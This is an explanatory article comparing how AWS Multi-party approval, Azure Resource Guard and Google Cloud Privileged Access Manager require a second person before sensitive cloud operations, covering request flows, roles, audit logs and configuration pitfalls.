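# Multi-party approval services in AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

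## What are multi-party approval services?

Multi-party approval services are features of cloud computing platforms that stop one account holder from carrying out certain sensitive operations alone. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one called Multi-party approval, Microsoft Azure builds one around Resource Guard (a component of its backup service), and Google Cloud has Privileged Access Manager. Each can act as an approval gate, which is a check in the platform that holds or refuses an action until someone other than the requester has approved it. The three providers put the gate in quite different places, and its place determines what an approver agrees to.

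### What one credential can do

A company that runs its systems in the cloud creates, changes and deletes its servers, databases and backups by sending calls over the network to the provider's programming interfaces. These interfaces make up the control plane. The company cannot prevent such changes by locking a machine room. Pressing "delete" in the provider's web console and running a script have much the same effect, since both send a call to the control plane.

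Any identity that can make such a call is a principal. Both people and programs can be principals. Programs usually run under their own identities, called service accounts, or service principals in Azure. Cloud platforms have also begun to issue separate identities to AI agents. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similarly broad definition in its catalogue of security controls, where the subjects of access control are "users or processes acting on behalf of users".

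Identity and access management (IAM) controls which principal may do what. It works largely through roles, which are named bundles of permissions. An administrator attaches permissions to a role once and then assigns it to every principal that needs it, which saves a great deal of work. However, NIST points out that a role can grant more access than its holder's job requires.

When a call arrives, IAM checks whether the principal has the required permission, and if so, the platform carries out the call. The check gives the same result for an engineer who has picked the wrong database, an employee with a grudge, a thief with a stolen password and an AI agent that has misread its instructions, because they all present valid credentials.

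Backups show how bad this can get, because a company relies on them when everything else is lost. Microsoft's training text *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* describes a tabletop exercise at Contoso, an invented company. The attacker phishes a single credential with the Backup Contributor role, weakens the backup protections, deletes every backup item, removes the vault that held them and deploys ransomware, all within 30 minutes. The timing is hypothetical, but the deletions are ordinary calls that the role permits. Insiders can also do this damage, and Microsoft warns elsewhere that administrators with elevated roles can delete backup data on purpose.

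Tighter permissions help up to a point. A company can, and probably should, give the role that allows deletion to two people instead of twenty, but someone still has to hold it, and anyone who does can act alone.

### The two-person rule

The usual remedy is much older than cloud computing. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, at least two cleared and certified people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a US nuclear weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) says the rule is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". It covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage, and both matter in the cloud.

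NIST applies the idea to computer systems as "dual authorization", which it also calls two-person control. An organisation chooses certain privileged commands, and the system executes them only with the approval of two authorized individuals. A separate entry in NIST's catalogue requires two qualified people to carry out the deletion of backups. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, because two people can collude. It also warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous when safety depends on an immediate response. The U.S. Air Force addresses the same problem by allowing its rule to be broken in an emergency. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists operations that cannot wait among the poor candidates for the service.

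At a missile base, both people watch the same act, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect one. By contrast, a cloud approver typically reads a request on a screen, perhaps hours later and in another country, and has to judge the act from its description.

### Three designs

AWS applies multi-party approval to individual operations. It publishes a fixed list of protected operations, and an organisation sets up a team of approvers for them. When someone requests a protected operation, AWS holds it while the team votes in an approval session, which can last up to 24 hours according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. Once M of the N approvers have approved, for example three out of five, AWS runs the operation automatically with the requester's own permissions. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, this process does not replace IAM. AWS checks the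 requester's permissions before it opens a vote, and they must still hold when the vote succeeds, so the team cannot authorise an operation that the requester has no permission to perform.

Azure uses permissions on a second resource rather than a vote. An administrator links a backup vault to a Resource Guard, a separate resource with its own permissions. After that, a critical operation on the vault succeeds only if the caller has sufficient permission on both the vault and the guard, as Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* explains. Critical operations are roughly those that could lead to the loss of backup data, as Raghuvanshi (2022) described them in *Azure Backup* when announcing the feature. An administrator who controls both resources can perform these operations alone, so Microsoft tells customers to have a different person own the guard and to keep the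 vault's administrator out of every role that would grant the required permission on it.

The service refuses a caller who lacks the second permission and does not keep the request pending. To proceed, the caller must get the guard's owner to grant them a suitable role temporarily, either manually or through Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM), a service that grants roles for limited periods and can require approval first.

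Google Cloud's approval step comes even earlier, before the requester has permission to do anything sensitive. In Privileged Access Manager, an administrator creates an entitlement, a rule that sets who may request which roles, for how long and with whose approval. A requester then asks for a grant under that entitlement. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, if the request succeeds, the requester holds the roles until the grant expires, when the service removes them.

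Approval is optional in this design. Google Cloud suggests entitlements without approval for emergency responders, who may not have time to wait for a colleague. These grants still expire and appear in the audit log, but they are not an approval gate because no second person reviews them.

### Approving an operation, approving access

An AWS approver decides whether to allow one call. The portal shows who is asking, from which account and region, and for which operation. After the operation has run, the requester has no more standing permissions than before. A Google Cloud approver decides whether to grant a role for a set time, usually with a written justification to consider. Until the grant ends, the requester can make any call the role permits, including calls that neither of them had in mind. This difference between AWS's operation approval and Google Cloud's access approval affects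 nearly everything else about these services, and it matters especially for programs, which can make many calls in an hour.

Access approval has two advantages over operation approval. It reuses existing IAM roles, so it covers far more of the platform from the start. With operation approval, the provider has to build the check into each operation separately, and as of May 2026, AWS's published list contained seven operations across two services. Access approval also suits work that can't be split into single requests. An engineer repairing a production database may need dozens of calls and cannot know in advance which ones, so a separate vote on each would make the repair impractical.

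Azure falls between the two. The platform makes its check at the operation, yet what the guard's owner approves is normally a period. Microsoft describes the sequence: the vault administrator asks PIM for the role, the security administrator approves, the vault administrator holds the role for the agreed window, and Azure checks for the role when the critical operation arrives. The role covers the guard's protected operations in general. An owner who has one deletion in mind therefore appears to be allowing others too, for as long as the window stays open. (The same training text also has a looser passage in which each attempt at a protected operation generates a request to the owner. Its own note on PIM, and Microsoft's main description of the feature, put the approval before the attempt, and that more detailed account is the one to follow.)

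Suppose an engineer wants to delete the old backups of a server that the company has retired.

- On Azure, with a Resource Guard linked to the vault and its default settings in place, the deletion fails until the guard's owner gives the engineer the extra role. The engineer then tries again and it succeeds.
- On Google Cloud, the engineer has no permanent right to delete backups and requests a role that includes it, say for one hour. A colleague approves. For that hour the engineer can delete the old backups, and also any others that the grant covers.
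- On AWS, deleting backups is not on the list of protected operations. An engineer whose IAM permissions and the vault's retention rules allow the deletion can carry it out alone. If AWS were to add the operation, the team would vote on that particular deletion and its approval would extend to nothing else.

The AWS Backup operations that require a vote concern access to a logically air-gapped vault, an especially isolated kind of backup vault, and the vault's link to its approval team. Deleting backups is not among them, which may surprise readers of NIST's catalogue, where it is the textbook case for requiring two people.

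### Controls without a second person

Cloud platforms have other safeguards against destructive calls that are easily confused with approval. Deletion protection usually means a setting on a resource that makes the platform refuse to delete it until someone turns the setting off. A confirmation prompt makes the caller type a name or press a second button. Both are good at catching mistakes, but the principal that wants the deletion can usually also turn off the setting or complete the prompt, so they do little to stop someone who has stolen an administrator's credential. Azure also uses "Delete protection" in the Resource Guard's list of critical operations, but there it means stopping a backup and deleting its data, which is close to the opposite of the usual meaning.

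Immutable retention is much harder to get around than approval, because the platform prevents anyone from deleting a backup before a set date. Even two administrators working together cannot delete it early. According to Microsoft, locked immutability in Azure keeps recovery points in place until their retention period ends, and a related feature, soft delete, can keep deleted items recoverable for up to 180 days. The drawback is that a locked retention period makes no exceptions, even when a company has a good reason to delete something early, such as a compliance requirement. An approval gate does allow exceptions, which is its main advantage over a lock, but this also means that anyone who can mislead the approver can get a backup deleted.

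The two kinds of control work well together, and Microsoft recommends using both. A retention lock protects a vault only after someone has turned it on. Until then, a single administrator, or a thief with that administrator's credential, can weaken the settings or prevent the lock from being turned on. Resource Guard narrows that gap by requiring a second permission for changes such as disabling soft delete or immutability.

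### How the services arrived

Resource Guard is the oldest of the three services. *Protecting Azure Backups with Resource Guard* (2022), a post on the practitioner's blog Journey of the Geek, dates its introduction to 2021. The feature reached general availability (full release, after a preview) at different times for Azure's two kinds of backup store. Recovery Services vaults came first, on July 14, 2022, when Raghuvanshi announced the release and listed six critical operations that a guard could cover. A reader's comment under that announcement asked how a lone security administrator could serve a business that runs around the clock. Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2023) announced support for the other kind, Backup vaults, on October 3, 2023.

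Google's service grew out of a somewhat different concern. *Move from always-on privileges to on-demand access with new Privileged Access Manager* (Seelam and Ramani, 2024) focuses mainly on powerful roles that people hold permanently but rarely use, and presents approval as one of several ways to reduce such access. The post appeared on June 10, 2024, about a month after the preview opened. Google Cloud's *IAM release notes* date the preview to May 8 and general availability to September 16 of that year. They also list a preview on April 22, 2026 that let AI agents request and approve grants under their own identities.

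AWS launched Multi-party approval on June 17, 2025, with AWS Backup as the first service to use it. According to the AWS launch post, an attacker who gains root access to a company's account can lock the company out of backups that are still intact. The company can then request access from a clean account, and if the approval team votes in favor, AWS shares the backup vault with that account without needing the compromised one. This use is unusual because the vote opens access in an emergency, whereas the classic two-person rule restricts it. AWS (2025) nevertheless described the service's general purpose as the classic one of preventing any single person from making unilateral changes.

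The second integration is closer to that description. Since April 30, 2026, customers of AWS Payment Cryptography can require two or more people to approve a root certificate import before it takes effect, even if the requester has every IAM permission for it (AWS, 2026). The approach has also spread beyond the three big platforms. In its release note *Aug 4, 2026* (2026), the data-platform company Snowflake announced a "four-eyes" check on operations such as disabling multi-factor authentication and changing how long the platform retains data.

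## How does AWS Multi-party approval handle a request?

A requester starts a protected operation in AWS with an ordinary call to the control plane. An administrator has already linked an approval team to the account or backup vault, so AWS sends the call to that team for a vote. The requester may wait up to a day for the outcome.

### From the call to the vote

The IAM check comes before the vote, so approvers don't spend time on requests that could not run anyway.

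Besides permission for the operation itself, the requester needs `mpa:StartSession`, which allows it to open an approval session. AWS's *Requester tasks*, a guide for AWS Backup users, states that a request for vault access fails without this permission and that the failure appears in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. According to AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*, the ready-made policy `AWSBackupFullAccess` already includes the permission, so many backup administrators will never notice the extra requirement.

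With the permissions in place, the operation enters a pending state and AWS creates the session. Each approver receives an email with a link to the approval portal, a web application that they sign in to through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for an organisation's staff. The portal shows the requester's identity, the name of the operation, the time of the request and any comment from the requester. The comment is the requester's main chance to give a reason, and *GetSession*, AWS's reference page for the call that reads a session, lists a maximum length of 200 characters.

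An approver can approve or reject, and must confirm the vote with an emailed one-time code, a step that AWS (2026) announced in February.

### Automatic execution

Once the approvals reach the threshold, the requested operation runs automatically, and approvers who have not yet voted can ignore the email. AWS calls this completion strategy `AUTO_COMPLETION_UPON_APPROVAL`, and it is the only one AWS currently supports.

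The requester therefore cannot choose when the operation runs. A request made at 9 a.m. may run at midnight, when the last required approver approves it. The timing hardly matters for importing a certificate, but it would be important if AWS ever added an operation that interrupts a running system to its list.

AWS checks the requester's permissions a second time at the moment of approval, so a company can still stop a request after it is submitted. For example, if a security team learns that someone has stolen the requester's credential, it can remove the permission, and the operation will not run even if the approvers, unaware of the theft, later vote for it. As AWS describes it, this second check covers only permissions, so a person has to notice if the reason for the request has disappeared since the first approver voted.

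AWS counts a missing response as a rejection once the 24 hours are over. In a team of five with a threshold of three, a request therefore fails if three people reject it or don't respond, although the requester may have to wait the full 24 hours for the result if some don't respond. More generally, in a team of N with a threshold of M, any N − M + 1 approvers can block a request by rejecting it or not responding.

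### Session states

A requester or an auditor who looks up a session will find one of five statuses.

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| `CREATING` | AWS is still setting up the session |
| `PENDING` | The session is open and the threshold has not been met |
| `APPROVED` | The approvals reached the threshold in time |
| `FAILED` | The team rejected the request, or the session expired |
| `CANCELLED` | The session closed without a result, for example because the team's configuration changed |

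A session's status is `FAILED` if the request is rejected or expires, and a separate status code, `REJECTED` or `EXPIRED`, shows which happened. Another field gives the result of the operation itself as `EXECUTED`, `FAILED` or `PENDING`, so a session can be `APPROVED` although the operation has not run. A requester who lost a permission between the call and the last vote would presumably see this, if the AWS service involved lets requesters see the execution status. Not every service has to do so.

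AWS's documentation is less clear about which sessions administrators can cancel. *Cancel an approval session* says they can cancel unnecessary sessions, including those opened by mistake, but then limits cancellation to sessions in which an update or deletion of the team awaits approval. To stop a mistaken import, an administrator would do better to remove the requester's permission or ask the approvers to reject the request.

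### A worked example: importing a root certificate

AWS Payment Cryptography manages the cryptographic keys that payment systems use. When two companies exchange keys, for instance under the TR-34 standard, each must verify that the other's certificate is genuine. That verification starts from a root certificate, so a false root certificate would undermine every later exchange that relies on it. AWS documents the import of a root certificate from the first API call to the final result.

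The requester calls `ImportKey` with the certificate and a comment, which in AWS's example refers to a key exchange with a partner called XYZ. The comment is mandatory here but optional in AWS Backup. Payment Cryptography replies without waiting for the vote, so the reply gives `KeyState` as `CREATE_IN_PROGRESS`. Its `MpaStatus` block contains the status `PENDING` and the session's identifier and start time. The session in the example began at 10:15:30 UTC on April 27, 2026, so the team had until the same time on April 28 to vote. The reply still looks rather like a success, because it also contains an identifier for the new key, a list of the key's attributes and an `Enabled` field set to true.

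While the vote is open, the requester can call `GetKey` to check progress. If the team approves, `KeyState` changes to `CREATE_COMPLETE`, the session status changes to `APPROVED`, and the certificate is ready for use. If the team refuses or the one-day limit expires, the values are `CREATE_FAILED` and `FAILED`.

`Enabled` is true in all of AWS's sample replies, including the one for the failed import, even though nobody can use a key in the `CREATE_FAILED` state for cryptographic operations. A script that checks only for an identifier and an enabled key would wrongly treat the certificate as in place. Any program that calls a protected operation, including an AI agent, also has to check the state fields.

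The sample failure also includes a message that the session "expired or was denied", which doesn't tell the requester which happened. If colleagues refused the request, the requester may need to talk to them, but if they didn't respond in time, the requester can ask again when they are available. `GetSession` returns the status code, the expiry time, the size of the team, and each approver's response with the time it came in. To use it, the requester needs `mpa:` permissions for the team and the session, as well as access to the team, for example because an administrator has shared it with the requester's account. The requester also needs the session's identifier, which Payment Cryptography returns in its first reply but other AWS services may not return. A requester who meets these conditions can follow the vote as it happens, which is useful in an emergency, so approvers cannot assume their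 votes are secret from the requester.

After a failure, the requester must submit a new `ImportKey` request, and AWS opens a new session for it. Earlier approvals do not carry over, even if two of the three required had arrived before the deadline. AWS gives no reason for this, but it fits the idea of approving a single operation. The approvers voted on a particular certificate and explanation, and the new request may contain a different certificate or explanation.

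### The audit record

CloudTrail receives records of the import from two sources. When the session ends, Payment Cryptography logs an event with the key, the operation, the session's identifier and the outcome. In AWS's examples, the event's identity field contains Payment Cryptography because the service completes the import on the requester's behalf, so you can't identify the requester from this event alone.

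Multi-party approval logs a second event in the account that owns the approval team. This event lists who approved, who rejected and who did not respond, and it distinguishes a rejection from an expiry. Investigators need both events for a full record and can match them by session identifier. If different departments run the two accounts, investigators may need to arrange access to both.

AWS's sample event for a rejected session has the event name `SessionApproved`, although its status is `FAILED` and its code is `REJECTED`. This may just be an error in the documentation, but a company that builds alerts on these events would be safer relying on the status field.

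CloudTrail's standard event history covers 90 days, and a company that wants a longer record has to set one up. Approvers receive no email about the result and have to look it up in the portal, where AWS says past decisions remain available for up to a month.

### A vote that opens a way to recover data

The main vote in AWS Backup lets a company regain access to its backups after an attacker has locked it out, whereas the vote in the certificate example holds back a change. The attacker may have taken over the account that owns the vault or the organisation's management account. According to AWS, without the approval feature the company would have to go through AWS Support to regain its accounts.

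AWS recommends preparing for this with two organisations, each a group of accounts under one management account. The primary organisation contains the production systems and the vault. The separate recovery organisation contains the approval team and at least one recovery account, so an attacker who takes over the primary organisation has no control over the approval team.

1. An administrator creates the approval team in the recovery organisation and shares it with two accounts, the one that owns the vault and the recovery account.
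2. An administrator of the vault's account links the vault to the team.
3. After an attack, someone in the recovery account requests access to the vault.
4. If enough approvers agree, AWS Backup creates a restore access backup vault in the recovery account.

The restore access vault gives read-only access to the backups in the original vault and stores no data itself. A company that restores a server through it is restoring from the original backup. Its users can read and copy the backups but cannot change or delete them.

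This vote is unusual among AWS's approvals because the team approves a single operation, the creation of the access point, but that operation gives continuing access. Once the access point exists, the recovery account can browse the backups and restore from them, and AWS's instructions include no further vote for each restore. The approvers are therefore in a similar position to a Google Cloud approver. A mistake would also be serious, because backups tend to contain most of a company's information. AWS advises approvers to confirm through a separate channel that a request is genuine, which might mean a phone call.

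Recovery depends on preparation. At launch, AWS wrote that a company could request its vault from any account, even one outside its organisation. Its later implementation guide adds that someone must already have shared the team with that account. Otherwise, the company can share the team during the incident only if it still controls the account that owns the team. The guide also recommends keeping the vault's identifier offline, since the request form requires it, and using a different supplier for the recovery organisation's sign-in system so that one failure does not disable both sign-in systems.

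Smaller companies can use a simpler two-account arrangement within a single organisation. It protects against the loss of the account that owns the vault. It is a weaker defence against an attacker who gains access to the management account, because companies following AWS's guide set up the approval team there.

Because a request is rejected if approvers don't respond, their silence can prolong an outage. If they ignore a request for backups during a recovery, the company remains offline and has to start another session, whereas ignoring a request to import a certificate does little harm because the existing certificates stay as they were. AWS recommends regular recovery drills, which would show, among other things, whether approvers read their email.

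### Removing the gate

In both AWS Backup and Payment Cryptography, removing the link to the approval team is a protected operation that the current team must approve, so an administrator cannot switch off the approval requirement alone. For a backup vault, the current team must also approve its replacement by another team. This prevents an administrator from installing a friendlier team and then asking it for permission. Changes to an active team's membership or threshold also need that team's approval. A removal request that nobody answers fails after 24 hours, leaving the approval requirement in place.

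AWS makes an exception for the first link between a vault and a team, which takes effect without a vote because the vault has no team yet to hold one. How well the vault is protected therefore depends on which team a single administrator chose at the start. AWS suggests limiting that choice with a service control policy, a rule that applies across an organisation's accounts and can restrict which teams administrators may link to their vaults.

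Revoking access to a vault also requires the team's approval. This protects a company during a recovery, because an attacker who controls the vault's account could otherwise cut off the recovery account. But if the team has approved a fraudulent request, the vault's administrator cannot withdraw the access until enough approvers vote to revoke it. If approvers vote to delete the team, AWS Backup removes both the link and any restore access vaults that came from it.

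If too many approvers have left the company, the remaining ones cannot reach the approval threshold, even to appoint successors. AWS's *Troubleshooting* says the company can then open a support case with a statement of the business impact and an updated list of approvers. AWS reviews the case and, if it accepts it, tells the company how to recover the team. AWS staff take no part in ordinary votes, but here they decide whether the company gets its approval team back. This procedure seems hard to avoid, and it means that the protection multi-party approval provides depends partly on how carefully AWS examines such cases.

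### Dependence on US East (N. Virginia)

AWS divides its infrastructure into Regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. Customers can protect resources in any commercial Region, but they must create their approval teams in US East (N. Virginia). In Payment Cryptography's example, the key is in `us-east-2` (Ohio) and the approval session is in `us-east-1` (Northern Virginia).

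AWS's *Multi-party approval User Guide* (2025) warns that problems in N. Virginia may delay approvals for resources in other Regions. Trouble in the Region that hosts the company's IAM Identity Center can also delay the emails and temporarily keep approvers out of the portal. A session expires 24 hours after the request, so a long disruption would leave less time to vote. A company in Frankfurt that loses its systems while N. Virginia is disrupted might have to wait for that Region to recover before it could open its own backups.

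In normal operation, the service also sends some information across borders. It transfers requesters' comments between Regions during a session, and it transfers details of users and groups if Identity Center is outside N. Virginia. A company with strict rules on where it keeps personal data would have to consider this before naming its approvers.

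## How does Azure Resource Guard bring in a second person?

Microsoft calls the Resource Guard check multi-user authorization (MUA). The second person gives the caller permission on the guard before the protected operation, rather than voting on the call after it arrives.

### Two owners

In Microsoft's description, the backup administrator owns the vault and manages it day to day, while a second person, the security administrator, owns the Resource Guard and controls who has permission on it. The guard applies to everyone with write access to the vault, not just the backup administrator.

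Microsoft's published permissions for its built-in roles show how the check divides power. Backup Contributor, the most powerful backup role on a vault, includes permission to delete the link between the vault and its guard, but its holder also needs a corresponding permission on the guard to remove the link. Likewise, a security administrator with no role on the vault cannot delete its backups.

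Microsoft accepts that one person may fill both roles in a small organisation, provided they use separate accounts. This still helps against a thief who has stolen one password, but an administrator with both passwords can delete a backup by mistake or out of spite without anyone else's approval.

### The sequence

Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* describes the whole process, using the example of removing a vault's immutability setting.

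1. The security administrator creates the guard in the same Azure region as the vault. A description field can explain how to ask for access, and Azure shows this text to the administrators of linked vaults.
2. The security administrator gives the backup administrator the Reader role on the guard, which allows them to see it but not to perform protected operations.
3. The backup administrator links the vault to the guard.
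4. The backup administrator tries to turn off immutability. Azure refuses, with an error about insufficient permissions on the guard.
5. The backup administrator asks for the Backup MUA Operator role on the guard, either through PIM or by contacting the security administrator.
6. The security administrator reviews the request and, if it is genuine, grants the role for a limited time.
7. The backup administrator repeats the operation, and this time it succeeds.
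8. PIM removes the role at the end of the approved period. If the security administrator granted it manually, they must also remove it manually.

An administrator can link a vault to the guard alone, using their existing rights on the vault and the Reader role on the guard. Unlinking the vault, which turns the protection off, is a protected operation and needs the security administrator's cooperation.

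Microsoft strongly recommends attempting a protected operation after linking the vault, to confirm that Azure refuses it. Journey of the Geek published such a test in 2022, using a fictional administrator who had the Contributor role on the vault's subscription. Before the link, the administrator could change the vault's soft delete setting. Afterwards, despite the administrator's extensive rights on the vault, Azure blocked a change to a backup policy because the administrator had no authorization on the guard.

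### A refused call does not notify anyone

According to Microsoft's main description, the call in step 4 fails if Azure Resource Manager, the service that receives control-plane calls, finds that the role is missing. Azure does not pass the refused call on to the guard's owner, although the main text of Microsoft's training module suggests that it does. The owner finds out only when the backup administrator asks for the role. Part of the confusion may come from the word "request", which can mean either a call to Azure or an appeal to a colleague.

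A backup administrator who believed the main text of the module might try a deletion, see it fail and wait for an approval that nobody knew they needed. A script written on the same assumption could fail in the same way. The security administrator might expect to see the exact operation before approving it, but a PIM request concerns a role.

### Which role to grant

Several Azure roles would let the backup administrator past the check, but they differ in what else they allow.

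| Role on the guard | Perform protected operations | Change or delete the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | No | No |
| Backup MUA Operator | Yes | No |
| Backup MUA Admin | Yes | Yes |
| Contributor | Yes | Yes |

All of these still depend on the caller's rights on the vault. Someone with the Backup MUA Operator role on the guard but only the Backup Operator role on the vault still cannot delete backup data, because Backup Operator does not include that permission.

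Microsoft recommends granting only Backup MUA Operator, because the other two roles would let the backup administrator delete the guard. One guard can serve several vaults, so an administrator given one of those roles for an hour to do a single task could weaken the protection of unrelated vaults. Contributor is also a general Azure role that wasn't designed for this purpose.

Microsoft nevertheless originally told customers to use the Contributor role. When support for Backup vaults reached general availability in October 2023, Microsoft said that the backup administrator needed to gain Contributor on the guard. Some of its documentation still reflects that advice. *Tutorial* warns against leaving the backup administrator with permanent Contributor access but does not mention the two MUA roles, and *Unlock-AzDataProtectionResourceGuardOperation*, a reference page for a PowerShell command,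 still tells callers to make sure they have Contributor. A company that follows the older pages will probably get a working setup that grants more access than necessary.

Microsoft suggests the Backup MUA Admin role for the security administrator. According to its published permissions, this role can create, change and delete guards but can only read role assignments, so it doesn't let its holder give anyone the Backup MUA Operator role. Whoever grants that role manually needs a further role, such as Owner. In the Journey of the Geek test, the guard's owner had the Owner role on the entire subscription containing the guard.

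The Backup MUA Operator role includes every permission of the "action" type in Azure's data protection service, including permission to start a restore from a Backup vault. This breadth does little harm if the security administrator assigns the role only on the guard. But Microsoft's instructions also allow assigning it on the subscription that contains the guard, which would extend the role to any Backup vaults in that subscription.

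### What PIM adds

Microsoft recommends managing the role through PIM but doesn't require it. The security administrator first makes the backup administrator eligible for the role and decides how long the eligibility lasts. Eligibility only lets the backup administrator request activation when they need the role, and gives no access by itself.

To activate the role, the backup administrator chooses a duration and can enter a reason. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Identity Management* says that an organisation can set the maximum duration from one to 24 hours. If the approvers do not act within 24 hours, the backup administrator has to submit a new request, according to Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*. AWS has a similar deadline. Unlike an AWS requester, though, the backup administrator can choose when to act within the approved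 period, because approval in PIM does not run the operation.

The approver sees less about the operation than an AWS approver does. The sample activation request in Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* identifies the person, role, scope and duration. It has no field for a backup operation, since PIM handles roles of every kind. The sample is for eight hours and includes no justification, so an approver who received a similar request for a Resource Guard would have to ask what the access was for.

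Microsoft warns that PIM approves every request automatically unless the security administrator turns on the approval requirement for the Backup MUA Operator role. Without that requirement, the backup administrator would still have to request access, and PIM would still remove the role on time, but nobody else would have looked at the request.

Microsoft's instructions for Backup vaults make this mistake easier. They tell the security administrator to make the backup administrator eligible for Backup MUA Operator, but then to configure approvers for Contributor. According to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, each role on each resource has its own settings. Someone who followed the instructions literally could therefore require approval for Contributor but not for Backup MUA Operator. The parallel instructions for Recovery Services vaults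 name Backup MUA Operator in both places. The test that Microsoft recommends after linking a vault would not catch the error, because Azure would refuse the operation until the role was active, whether or not activation required approval. A company should also test that activation waits for an approver.

### While the role is active

Access granted for one deletion also covers the guard's other protected operations, on every linked vault where the backup administrator has the necessary rights. The backup administrator can even unlink the vault from the guard, because that requires the same Backup MUA Operator role. AWS requires a separate vote to remove its approval team, so its approvers know when they are giving up their control. Azure's security administrator may give it up while approving a routine deletion, and needs to check afterwards that the vault is still linked. The role expires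 on schedule, but changes made with it remain, so an unlinked vault stays unlinked and a shortened retention policy stays short.

Locked immutability still holds against a caller with every relevant role, and so does soft delete if the company has made it always-on.

For Backup vaults, before deleting a backup instance through PowerShell, the caller runs an unlock command that names the operation and that instance. The command returns a time, which Microsoft's *UnlockDeleteResponse interface* identifies as the unlock's expiry time. This only superficially resembles AWS's approval of individual operations, because the caller can unlock the deletion without a second person, using the role they already hold, and can do the same for the next backup instance.

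When the approved period ends, PIM removes the role within seconds, but the change can be slower to take effect because some applications cache permissions. In January 2024, a Microsoft employee answering a question about storage permissions on Microsoft's Q&A forum wrote that role changes can take up to 10 minutes. A backup administrator may therefore be refused access just after approval, or possibly keep access for a few minutes after it should have ended. Administrators who finish early can give up the role, but not in the first five minutes.

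A manual grant does not expire, so the security administrator has to remember to remove the role. If they forget, the backup administrator keeps permission on both the vault and the guard and can carry out every later operation without asking anyone. Microsoft's training module calls this self-approval. A thief who steals the backup administrator's password could do the same. The failure is hard to notice because the vault is still linked to its guard and its settings look correct. Repeating the refusal test after each manual grant would reveal it, as would regularly checking the guard's role assignments.

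### Where to put the guard

Azure organises resources into subscriptions, which are containers for billing and permissions. Each subscription belongs to a tenant, an organisation's directory of users and programs. The guard can be in the vault's subscription, in another subscription in the same tenant, or in a different tenant. Microsoft rates the three placements as follows.

| Placement of the guard | Isolation | Administrative cost |
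|---|---|---|
| Same subscription as the vault | Least | One subscription; permissions on individual resources need care |
| Another subscription, same tenant | Medium | Two subscriptions to manage |
| Another tenant | Most | Two directories to manage, and harder testing |

A shared subscription is risky because a role on the subscription also applies to the resources inside it. Maggie Simpson had Contributor on her whole subscription. If the guard had been there too, she would have had Contributor on the guard, and the test would have shown no protection. A shared subscription can work only if the company gives backup staff narrower roles and keeps them narrow even when someone urgently needs wider access.

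A separate subscription solves this problem but leaves both resources under the same tenant. *Protecting of Critical operations of backup using Azure Resource Guard*, a practitioner's blog post, points out that ordinary permissions and PIM cannot stop someone with full access to the subscription or tenant. A guard in a second tenant is meant to stop such a person. AWS recommends a separate recovery organisation for much the same reason.

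A separate subscription is probably a sensible minimum for many companies. Microsoft's training module recommends it, and also recommends that a dedicated security team or account own the guard. A second tenant makes more sense for a company that fears an attack on its whole directory and has the staff to run another directory. The guard must always be in the same region as the vault, so a company with vaults in four regions needs at least four guards.

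### Signing in to a second tenant

When the guard is in another tenant, the security administrator invites the backup administrator into that tenant as a guest and assigns the role to the guest account. The backup administrator then switches to that tenant and activates the role in PIM. When they attempt the protected operation in the Azure portal, they select the guard's directory and press "Authenticate" to prove their identity in it. Azure does not require this authentication step when the vault and the guard share a tenant.

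A program does the same with access tokens, which are short-lived proofs of identity. As Microsoft explains for calls between tenants in general, the program sends a primary token from the tenant that manages the subscription and up to three auxiliary tokens, one for each other tenant involved. Azure Resource Manager runs the call under the identity in the primary token and uses the auxiliary tokens to decide whether the call may access resources in the other tenants. If any token has expired, the call fails with error code 401, and the response identifies the tenant whose token expired. An expired token is a different problem from a missing role, so another approval from the security administrator will not fix it.

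Guest accounts can weaken the separation if the security administrator uses one too. In the Journey of the Geek test, both administrators' accounts came from the Windows directory that supplied the vault's tenant, and the guard's owner entered the second tenant as a guest. This setup was enough to demonstrate the check, but an attacker who had taken over the shared directory could presumably impersonate both people. A company that pays for a second tenant would do better to create the guard owner's account there, with its own sign-in method.

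## How does Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager approve access?

A Google Cloud requester normally starts without the sensitive role, and approvers in Privileged Access Manager decide whether to grant it. Azure's backup administrator, by contrast, already has rights on the vault and lacks only a permission on the Resource Guard.

### Entitlements and grants

According to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, an entitlement can offer up to 30 roles to up to 20 requesters, each of which can be a group. The service is meant to replace permanent roles with temporary access. The administrator who writes the entitlement sets the maximum duration, which can be from 30 minutes to seven days, compared with a limit of 24 hours in Azure's PIM.

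Each entitlement belongs to a project, a folder or an organization. A project contains resources such as databases and file storage, a folder groups projects, and the organization contains them all. A role granted at one level also applies to everything below it, so an entitlement on the organization can give access to every project in it.

A grant's record starts with the request and, if the request succeeds, also tracks the access. Even when the entitlement names a group, only the member who requested access receives the role.

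To create an entitlement, an administrator needs permission to change the resource's IAM policy, and anyone with that permission can also grant roles directly. The approval step therefore restricts requesters but not the administrators who set it up. AWS is stricter because the current approval team must agree to its own replacement. On August 3, 2026, Google Cloud partly addressed this gap with a preview feature that lets an organization write rules restricting how users create and modify entitlements and grants.

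### From request to access

Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* sets out the requester's side, and a typical request runs as follows.

1. The requester looks through the entitlements open to them and chooses one.
2. They enter a duration, up to the entitlement's maximum, and a justification if the entitlement demands one.
3. If the entitlement requires approval, the service emails the approvers, who approve or deny the request.
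4. The service gives the requester the roles.
5. The requester does the work with ordinary calls to the control plane.
6. When the period ends, the service removes the roles.

A mandatory justification is a weak check on its own. The service verifies only that the text is not empty, according to Google Cloud's programming reference, *Package google.cloud.privilegedaccessmanager.v1*. A single letter would pass, so the approver has to reject poor explanations.

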